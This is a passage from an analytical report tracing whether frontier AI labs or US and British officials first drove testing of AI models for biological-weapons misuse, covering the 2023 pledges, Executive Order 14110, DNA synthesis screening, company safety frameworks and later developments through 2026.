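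The experts' claim is strongest on the details of policy. Alstott's recommendations on DNA, Esvelt's purchases and IARPA's earlier research all concerned the sale of genetic material, which the labs' chatbot tests did little to address. There is less evidence that the experts prompted the labs to begin testing. Open Philanthropy's leaders knew Anthropic's founders and could have privately suggested testing for biological risks long before 2023, but no such conversation is on record. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, may have thought of it himself.

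## Whether officials repeated the labs' priority or changed it

In 2023 officials both repeated the labs' priority and changed it. On testing chatbots for help with biological weapons, they mostly repeated what OpenAI and Anthropic had already done, and gave it wider reach and some legal force. They also acted on DNA sales, biological data and biological design tools, which the labs' chatbot tests had hardly covered and which Amodei left out of his recommendations to the Senate in July.

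Comparing official texts with the labs' work can show more about what officials added than about what they copied. If the two match, it may only be because officials and labs shared an adviser, but a measure that no lab had tried or proposed probably came from outside the labs.

### The bills on AI and biosecurity

On 18 July 2023, members of both parties announced legislation on AI and biological weapons in the House and Senate. This was three days before the White House announced the companies' pledges and a week before Amodei testified. Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw introduced *H.R. 4704* (2023) in the House. Eshoo had written to the White House on the subject nine months earlier. Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, sponsored the matching Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

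The bill would have required the health department's head of emergency preparedness to assess whether AI could help people develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons, on purpose or by accident. It named large language models and open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Markey and Budd proposed a second bill, under which the department would write a strategy for dealing with such threats and, FedScoop reported, eventually send it to Congress.

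The risk-assessment bill left the health department to find out how serious the danger was and gave developers no duties. This differed from what the labs were doing and from what Amodei asked for a week later, when he called for developers to be required to pass safety tests before releasing a model.

The sponsors' public case rested on work from outside the frontier labs. In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, Budd's office cited two studies, the toxic-molecule paper (which it misdated to 2019) and the MIT classroom exercise. In *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), Markey's office listed four research or policy groups that endorsed the risk-assessment bill: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In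 June, Markey had also joined Senator Gary Peters in asking the head of Congress's audit office to assess the harms of generative AI. Peters had asked Matheny about toxins and chemical weapons in March.

Of the official acts of 2023, these bills show the least influence from the labs. The labs could still have influenced the sponsors in private briefings, which a press release would not normally mention. But Eshoo had made her argument in October 2022, before OpenAI published its weapons tests, and the bill's reference to open-source models fits her earlier complaint about models that companies release without safeguards.

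The bills also had little effect. The House bill reached a health subcommittee on 21 July and went no further (LegiScan, 2023). They are better evidence of where some lawmakers got their concern than of what the government did about it.

### The July 2023 commitments

The companies made eight pledges at the White House. In the first, they promised to red-team their models for misuse, harm to society and "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The full White House text then lists the five subjects that would get significant attention:

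- biological, chemical and radiological risks, including whether a model could "lower barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- what a model can do when connected to other tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- harms to society, such as bias and discrimination

The first pledge's list of tests contained little that was new. OpenAI had already examined GPT-4 for something close to all five. At the July hearing, Blumenthal noted that Anthropic had also considered self-replication in its tests of Claude. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, described red teaming as something many AI companies already did.

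But the order of the list was new. In the system card, biological weapons were one of four weapons domains within one of twelve unranked risks. The pledges put biology first and left out nuclear weapons. Four days later Amodei gave the Senate a similar list, asking that testing give top priority to misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials. He also left nuclear weapons off this list, though he mentioned them elsewhere. The resemblance might mean that Anthropic had helped to write the pledges, but Amodei testified after they were made, so he could have been following them.

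The pledges also extended the work to more companies. Two labs are known to have already hired outside specialists to test for biological misuse. Seven companies promised to draw on independent experts and, as far as they responsibly could, to publish their safety evaluations. Eight more companies made pledges in September. This fits the definition of amplification well because officials spread an existing practice without changing it much.

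The companies' pledges did little to bind them to act on biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal called the pledges "unspecific and unenforceable" at the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect whether they released a model.

The strongest sign that the pledges followed the labs' version of the danger is which models they covered. Where a pledge concerned particular models, it applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A biological design tool would hardly ever qualify. The pledges therefore dealt with the risk of a chatbot helping an amateur, which OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for, and left out the molecule-designing software that Ekins and Eshoo had warned about. They left it out even though at least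 one of the companies made AI for biology, since Google owned DeepMind, which had developed AlphaFold.

### How the White House and the companies reached the commitments

The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) outlines the contacts. In May Biden and Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity, which the White House hosted. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June, and Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups in early July. The administration also consulted 20 other governments, including Britain's, about the pledges.

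The meeting on cybersecurity shows that companies could get a subject onto the White House's agenda by asking. The fact sheet mentions no similar request about biology, but by then officials had probably heard about biological risks from Casagrande, who brought his box of test tubes to the White House complex that spring.

Amodei claimed that the labs' existing work had a modest influence on the commitments. Anthropic had been trying out a way to warn other companies about dangers it found in its biology tests. He told senators that companies were doing much of this voluntarily and that "you see some of it coming up in the commitments". The second pledge, on sharing information about dangerous capabilities, resembles what he described. Anthropic had also given the government and other labs its views on protecting models from theft, which the third pledge covers. If officials used either idea,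 a lab helped decide the policy's content, but neither idea is specific to biology.

White House officials talked to reporters mostly about what would come next. On 20 July, an unnamed official said the administration was preparing executive action with "more of a government role" (The Washington Times, 2023). KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reports that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the pledges.

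These accounts describe meetings and intentions but don't identify who put biology at the top of the list, and the finished text can't show this either. Successive drafts with dates and comments would. Without them, the comparison supports the labs' claim that they did the testing first, but it doesn't show whether a company or an official decided to put biology first.

### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

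Biden's order of 30 October contained far more about biology than the pledges did. As published in the Federal Register, it gives biological duties to several departments, research funders and some AI developers. The table compares the main duties with the labs' own tests and with Amodei's three recommendations of July. He had recommended protecting the AI supply chain (from chip-making equipment to finished models), requiring tests of new models, and funding research on how to test them. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the testing.

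| Measure in the order | Who had to act | Counterpart in the labs' tests or Amodei's proposals | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on tests related to biological weapons | Developers of the most powerful models | OpenAI and Anthropic had run such tests | A legal duty to give the government the results |
| Guidance and benchmarks for testing | NIST | Amodei had proposed a similar role for NIST | Official standards, with biosecurity as one focus |
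| Tools to test models for biological, chemical and nuclear threats | Energy Department | The labs had their own tests | Tests that the government would own |
| Report on AI and CBRN threats, with advice on regulation | Homeland Security Department | The labs had studied their own models | An assessment of which types of model were dangerous |
| Study of AI and biosecurity | Defense Department, through the National Academies | None | A focus on models trained on biological data |
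| Lower reporting threshold for biological models | Developers of those models | None | Rules for models much smaller than leading chatbots |
| Synthesis screening | White House science office, research funders and others | None | A condition on federal research money |
| Security reviews of government data | Federal agencies | None | Checks on data that could help someone build weapons |

The labs' work has a counterpart to every measure on testing general-purpose models, but to none of the measures on DNA, biological data or models trained on that data.

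### Model testing: from the pledges to the order

In the reporting rule, officials built closely on the July pledges. Until NIST had written its guidance, developers had to report the results of tests they had carried out on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software weaknesses, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These correspond to the first four subjects in the pledges, in the same order, and the phrase about lowering the barrier to entry is nearly the same.

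Officials almost certainly worked from the pledges when they drafted the order, but they made changes. They dropped harms to society from the list, narrowed "bio, chemical, and radiological risks" to biological weapons alone, and named "non-state actors" as the concern. They also defined the models covered by the rule partly by whether a model could make CBRN weapons much easier for "non-experts" to obtain or use. OpenAI had described this danger in March and Anthropic in July, whereas Matheny's March warning had been mainly about states.

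On chatbots, then, the order amplified a concern that the labs had been the first to test for and describe. That doesn't mean a lab influenced the drafters directly. Companies and officials had produced the pledges together, and RAND, which reportedly recommended parts of the reporting rules, had its own interest in attacks by non-state actors. The matching wording shows that the order drew on the pledges, but not who first supplied the wording.

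Some of the similarities between the order and Amodei's testimony are weaker evidence of a link. The order required the Energy Department's tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, and Amodei had based his forecast on a "straightforward extrapolation", but anyone worried about fast progress might have chosen that word. Giving NIST a central role was an obvious choice, since the agency had already published a framework for managing AI risks and the July pledges referred to it.

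The order gave the labs' priority legal force, but less than Amodei had wanted. To make companies report, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Matheny had recommended for a similar purpose in April. At first companies had to disclose the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, so one that had run no such tests would have had nothing to disclose. Amodei had proposed compulsory tests that could block a release.

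### A lower threshold for biological models

The order set a temporary reporting threshold based on how much computing a developer used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins.

The order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed, a cluster just large enough for that rule would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the general one in a million seconds, or almost 12 days. Officials were evidently worried about biological models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

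Neither Amodei nor Matheny, who proposed thresholds of his own in April, had asked for a separate biological threshold. The measure also fits poorly with the order's definition of a reportable model, which requires training on broad data, tens of billions of parameters and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. A model trained mainly on protein sequences might meet none of these conditions. Somebody may therefore have added the lower threshold to a rule that others had written for general-purpose models, though the wording doesn't show who. Either way, officials changed the labs' priority by treating specialised biological models as a danger in their own right.

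The measures on data support the same conclusion. The Defense Department had to commission a study that would cover the security implications of training AI on government-held or government-funded biological data, especially data on pathogens. Federal agencies had to review their own data for anything that could help someone develop CBRN weapons, including by training an AI system. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, the think tank CSET explains that the government owns, partly funds or contributes to many of the databases used to train biological tools. Only the government could decide what to do with its own data, although labs could test their own chatbots without official help.

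### Synthesis screening: an older agenda in an AI order

Officials repeated the labs' priority by backing model tests and added to it by backing DNA synthesis screening. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to obtain a dangerous virus and then orders the DNA to make it. Tests like those in the July pledges might lead the developer to block the chatbot's answer. Screening happens at the next step, when the DNA seller checks the order and the customer, and it can stop the purchase whether the advice came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Labs had worked on the first step before officials did, but the government already had a policy on the second more than a decade before GPT-4.

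The health department finished voluntary guidance for DNA sellers in 2010, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023). A revision was under way by June 2022, two months before OpenAI began recruiting testers. An expert group organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative submitted comments that month, which a 2024 letter from members of the U.S. Congress cites. By then, IARPA had spent five years developing better screening software.

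Lawmakers took up synthetic DNA in July 2023, alongside their bills on AI. Hickenlooper and Budd wanted the health department to update its guidance and build a database of dangerous sequences. Eshoo and Markey's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) went further. It would have had the department require sellers of synthetic DNA, or makers of the machines that produce it, to screen for misuse. Anyone receiving federal money could then have bought only from suppliers the department had verified. The bill's Senate text does not mention AI.

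Three months later Biden's order included a version of the last requirement. The White House science office had 180 days to write a screening framework that would "encourage" sellers to take part. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had another 180 days to make their grant recipients buy only from suppliers that followed it. Markey later said in *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research* that the order advanced measures from the bill. As a sponsor, he had reason to claim credit, but the texts of the bill and the order support him on the funding rule. The timing also weakens the case that RAND supplied the idea, since Alstott recommended DNA screening to senators two months after the bill appeared.

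The order left out the bill's general requirement to screen, probably because the president could not impose one alone. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked senators in November to let the health department regulate every purchase, whoever paid for it (Inglesby (2023), in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*). If the department lacked that power, the attacker in the example could still look for a seller that didn't screen. The order put pressure on federally funded researchers, and through them on companies that wanted their business, but not on AI labs.

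The DNA industry, rather than the AI industry, helped officials shape this addition. Inglesby told the senators that his centre, other biosecurity specialists and leaders of the DNA industry had been calling for such a framework. The thirteen organisations and companies that supported the 2024 letter to the science office included the DNA seller Twist Bioscience but no frontier lab. Companies that already screened had a commercial reason to want common rules, because a less careful competitor can save money by not screening.

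The labs may still have contributed indirectly. The order justifies screening partly by warning that the misuse of synthetic DNA could be "substantially increased by AI's capabilities". The government had relied on voluntary guidance for 13 years before it included the funding rule in an order about AI. The labs had helped to create public alarm about chatbots, and that alarm may have given specialists and lawmakers the chance to get an older biosecurity proposal adopted.

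Without that chance, work on the guidance and the bills would probably have continued, since neither depended on AI, and the health department did issue its revised guidance in 2023. The proposal also outlasted the order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. A year later, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that DNA sellers still had no legal duty to screen, and traced a new bill back to the one from Eshoo and Markey. Two senators introduced legislation to require screening in February 2026, as Reuters reported in *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). The AI order probably let officials act faster in 2023, and without going through Congress.

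### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The British government did less to change the priority itself, but it moved some of the testing into government. It announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, three months before Amodei invited governments to lead such testing, so his testimony cannot explain the announcement. The taskforce recruited researchers to examine advanced models. Its independence from the companies was new, but it did the same kind of work as the labs and depended on them for access to their newest models.

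In November the taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute. Inglesby welcomed it and a US institute at NIST as places where researchers could evaluate new risks, including those from combining AI and biotechnology. By the end of 2023, both governments were preparing to check for themselves what companies had previously checked with specialists they chose.

Britain also hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States and 27 other countries signed a declaration there which, in Inglesby's words, recognised "the special risks that AI poses in biotechnology". OpenAI and Anthropic had both published such warnings months before. The declaration created no duty to test a model or screen an order, but it gave the concern the backing of 28 governments, which no company could have arranged alone.

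The declaration came two days after Biden signed the order, but the two governments did not reach the same conclusion independently. The White House had consulted Britain about the July pledges before announcing them, so British officials knew more than three months before the summit opened that Washington and the companies had put biological risks first on their list.

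## Whether companies would have tested for biological misuse without government pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have tested for biological misuse without government pressure, since both began before any known government request. This is harder to say of the other five companies that signed the July 2023 commitments. One way to find out is to compare what each of the seven published before and after signing. Another is to look at what companies did after January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which removed some of the federal pressure.

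### Before the pledges

Of the seven companies, only OpenAI had published detailed findings on weapons before 21 July 2023, in the GPT-4 system card. Anthropic had spent about six months on its biology study but published no account of it until after the announcement that day. The public record at the time therefore understated Anthropic's work, and the other companies may also have done more than they published.

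In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in a Google DeepMind paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, that developers should test models for abilities that could lead to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths. One of the nine abilities they listed was acquiring weapons, for example by assembling a bioweapon with human help. But the tests Google DeepMind had under way dealt with manipulation. In one game, a model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. The closest thing to a weapons test the paper cited was OpenAI's check of whether GPT-4 could buy certain chemicals.

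Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and the co-authors included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic but nobody from a government. They had discussed the subject at two events in February 2023, three months before Biden and Harris met the heads of the labs. People at all three labs therefore supported testing whether models could help with biological weapons at about the time the White House talks began, and probably earlier. This counts against the idea that officials had to persuade the labs, although the group gave biology no priority over the other eight abilities.

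Meta released *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the model of that name, days before the announcement. More than 350 people had tried to draw harmful replies out of the models. In its one sentence on weapons, Meta reported that it had tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". It named eleven fields from which it had drawn experts, including election fraud and creative writing but not biology, though the list may have been incomplete. Meta did not say when it ran the weapons tests, so it could have run them on its own initiative or because it knew what it was about to sign.

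Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection are not known to have run biological tests before the pledges. Microsoft did share a board with OpenAI that reviewed powerful models, including GPT-4, before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". Inflection announced the pledges in a post, *The precautionary principle*, which discussed red teaming in general and gave elections as its example of where companies needed to go further and faster. Biology was apparently not Inflection's first concern, although it was at the top of the list the company signed that day.

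### After the pledges

Much of the evidence for the next few months comes from policies that companies wrote because another government asked for them. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain asked the companies to describe their safety practices in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

Two companies linked new work on biology to the White House pledges. Microsoft wrote that it was preparing to have outside experts test any powerful new models it trained itself, on subjects including biosecurity, "consistent with our July commitment". Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described an effort to find out whether the company's models presented a biosecurity risk. It said Inflection was increasing its use of expert testers in line with the July commitments and was expanding into CBRN risks. These statements are the clearest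 signs that the pledges influenced any company. However, "consistent with" is a weaker claim than "because of", and companies writing for a government had reason to show that their promises were working.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon said that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond what someone could do with the internet alone. This is the right comparison for measuring uplift, but Amazon did not say which dangers it had compared. It named no biological or CBRN tests, three months after promising to give the subject significant attention.

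OpenAI changed how it described work it had already done. In its answer to the British government, it wrote that outside testers had examined GPT-4 for four "frontier risks": help with CBRN weapons, cyber risk, the use of tools, and self-replication. These match the first four subjects in the July pledges, in the same order. Seven months before this answer, OpenAI had presented weapons as one of twelve unranked risks. The pledges came too late to have caused the tests, but they may have changed which results OpenAI emphasised. Or OpenAI may have proposed the list itself.

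Google and Meta added the most to what they had published before. For *Gemini* (2023), which Google later revised, testers asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Specialists judged how accurate each answer was and how much a non-expert could do with it. For chemistry, Google used more than 360 questions with fixed answers and no human judges. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

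Google based its choice of test subjects more on its own plan than on the White House pledges. It tested for persuasion and situational awareness (a model's ability to reason about its own surroundings), which Shevlane and colleagues had listed but the pledges had not, and it cited their paper to explain the tests. However, it replaced the paper's "weapons acquisition" category with the government's category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

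*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a controlled experiment on the subject, to which Meta had given one sentence a year earlier. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, equipped with web search and a collection of hundreds of scientific papers. Meta found no significant benefit from the model and judged the risk of releasing it to be low. It had a particular reason to test before release, because it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

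| Company | Published before 21 July 2023 | Published in about the year after | Likely effect of the pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Findings from weapons tests of GPT-4 | Safety framework and an experiment with 100 people | Small, since testing began in 2022 |
| Anthropic | Nothing yet on its biology study | Outline of the study and a safety framework | Small, since the study was almost complete |
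| Google | A plan to test for dangerous abilities, including help with weapons | CBRN tests of Gemini, partly graded by specialists | Possible, though Google largely followed its own plan |
| Meta | One sentence on weapons tests of Llama 2 | Controlled experiment with Llama 3 | Possible |
| Microsoft | No biological tests of its own | Plans for outside tests on biosecurity | Probable |
| Inflection | No biological tests | A biosecurity effort and plans for CBRN testing | Probable |
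| Amazon | No biological tests | A general comparison with the internet | None visible |

The pledges probably mattered most to companies that were not leading the field in testing, but even for them the evidence is mixed. Models improved greatly during the year, which gave every developer more to worry about. OpenAI had also published a weapons test that other companies could copy without encouragement from officials. The signatories had promised to publish their safety evaluations as well as run them, so some of the apparent growth in testing may only be growth in publication.

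Official requests also did not make companies do everything officials wanted. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' answers with 42 practices that Britain recommended on the same day, and found that the companies fell short.

### The first two safety frameworks

The pledges did not settle what a company should do if a test found something dangerous. Anthropic addressed this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels adapted from the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. A model can reach the third level by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic promised not to release such a model without stronger protections, and to pause training if its safety measures fell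 behind.

OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The company would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

Both companies went beyond their July promises by tying decisions about release to the results of biological tests. No law required either framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, states that companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in September 2023.

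But Britain was pressing companies on the same subject that autumn. The first of its nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", which is very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. Officials may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from the same advisers. According to Microsoft, OpenAI was still working on its policy in October, so the approaching summit could have affected when OpenAI finished it.

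Government pressure is easier to see in the later frameworks. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three. There was also pressure within the industry. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, the safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023.

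### OpenAI's experiment with 100 people

In January 2024 OpenAI published the kind of comparison missing from its rough tests of GPT-4. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. RAND's experiment had 45 participants, less than half as many, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of such studies.

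OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists used a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon, the consultancy that had tested models for Anthropic, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. Gryphon's specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

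On a ten-point scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than biologists without it, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for biologists and 0.41 points higher for students. Neither group saved any time. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

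The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. With 25 people in each group, a simple one-sided test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the average person with the model does better than about three-quarters of those without it. The correction for many comparisons made a benefit even harder to detect. OpenAI argued that standard statistical tests were a poor fit for a warning system because they mainly guard against false alarms, and missing a danger does more harm than raising an alarm too soon.

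OpenAI also learned that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected. It thought a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise probably held attackers back more than a lack of information. OpenAI could have used these findings as an excuse to drop the subject, but it called for more testing and advertised jobs on the team responsible for it.

OpenAI presented the study as part of its Preparedness Framework and as a possible "tripwire" that would show when a model needed more caution. It cited the White House and two researchers, including Sandbrink, to explain why biological misuse mattered. It did not mention the July pledges or the reporting rule in Biden's order, issued three months earlier. Casagrande, who in December had criticised the lack of large comparisons, was a co-author. The experiment most likely grew out of OpenAI's earlier tests and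 criticism like Casagrande's, although the White House's interest gave the company another reason to publish.

### What companies did after the order was gone

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which gave companies an opportunity to do less. The administration was also losing the staff who might have pressed them. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, cites anonymous former officials who said that as many as 30 people worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full time. Trump had asked for a new policy on synthesis screening by August 2025, but officials had not produced one a year later. A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening an inadequate Biden policy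 and remained committed to the issue.

Over the same period, the labs tightened their safeguards. Four months after the revocation, Anthropic applied the third level of its framework to Claude Opus 4, adding software that checked questions and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. That summer, OpenAI decided its models were close to its "high" threshold for biology. It briefed the administration and invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss using its systems for biological defence. Google also kept testing, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a check of whether its model could significantly help "a low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties.

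By August 2026, Anthropic was withholding protein design and other advanced biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*.

The labs were now warning an administration that had fewer biosecurity specialists of its own. Companies that had tested for biological misuse only to satisfy the Biden White House would probably have cut back, so this is good evidence that the labs had reasons to continue that did not depend on Biden's order. Anthropic gave one such reason in March 2025, when it wrote that the work "helps us move faster, not slower", because planning tests and safeguards in advance lets a company develop new models with more confidence.

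The labs' conduct in 2025 is weaker evidence about 2023. By 2025 the models knew far more biology, and the labs had hired specialists and published promises they could not quietly drop. A company might have started testing under pressure in 2023 and continued in 2025 because the evidence of danger had become more convincing. The early dates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's first tests are better evidence on this point than anything the two companies did later.

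Companies also still faced pressure from outside the White House. The European Union's AI Act was introducing duties for developers of general-purpose models, and California passed a law in September 2025 that required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic introduced its new safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before either set of duties took effect, but it knew the European rules were coming. Any lab whose model had helped with an attack would also have faced lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation, regardless of who was president.

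Some federal interest remained. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported national-security testing and synthesis screening, and Anthropic praised it for both. Federal and British institutes continued to test Claude before release, by voluntary agreement. In spring 2026, after new models proved able to break into computer networks, officials began to support the kind of oversight they had rejected a year earlier. The revocation therefore reduced official pressure but did not remove it, so what companies did afterward is not a clean test of what they would do without it.

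Companies may not restrain themselves consistently, because customers can pull them in the opposite direction from their safety staff. In August 2026 Anthropic relaxed the biological limits on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the protections that American companies used. Evidently, not every developer that can build a powerful model adds the same safeguards. But this difference is weak evidence about the effect of government pressure, because users can strip safeguards out of a downloaded model, which gives its developer less reason to add them.

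### The letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 lab leaders asked Congress for a law on synthetic DNA (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Senior figures from five of the seven companies from July 2023 signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Nobody signed for Amazon or Inflection.

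The signatories wanted Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders and customers, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. Makers of synthesis machines would have to screen too. The signatories called the evidence on current danger "genuinely mixed" but saw a real possibility that AI would help attackers overcome the lack of knowledge that had held them back.

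No official is known to have pushed the labs into signing, and in the letter they asked for more regulation than the government had managed to produce. But the duties would fall on DNA companies, so the labs gave up little by supporting them. The labs were also joining an effort that others had started. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, had organised the letter. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a screening bill in February, four months before the labs signed.

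No frontier lab had backed the 2024 letter from members of Congress about screening. The 2026 signatories wrote that scientists and governments had recognised the case for screening "for decades". Several specialists who had argued for screening in 2023, including Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, signed alongside the executives. By this measure, the labs followed the biosecurity specialists by about three years.

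### Why nuclear testing was different

Labs could begin testing for biological misuse without government help because much of the relevant knowledge was published or known to specialists they could hire. Gryphon could write questions and tell whether a model's answers were right. OpenAI, Meta and Google also tested their models on nuclear weapons, but the most sensitive nuclear knowledge is classified. Private testers without access to it can't be sure which answers would help someone build a weapon, and testers with access can't include it in a company's test.

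Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's staff tested Claude in a classified setting. Anthropic shared methods it had developed for other dangers, and the agency adapted them to nuclear ones. This need for official testers might also explain why the July pledges left out nuclear weapons, although neither the White House nor the companies gave a reason.

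Even in this partnership, where Anthropic depended on the government for knowledge it lacked, the company apparently sought that knowledge out rather than being pressured to. Anthropic says it "spearheaded" the partnership.

Labs needed officials less in biology, which makes it more believable that they started testing on their own. They still needed officials for information about potential attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that governments know more about these people's plans and intentions. A lab can measure what its model would tell a potential attacker, but it knows much less about how many there are or what they are trying to do.
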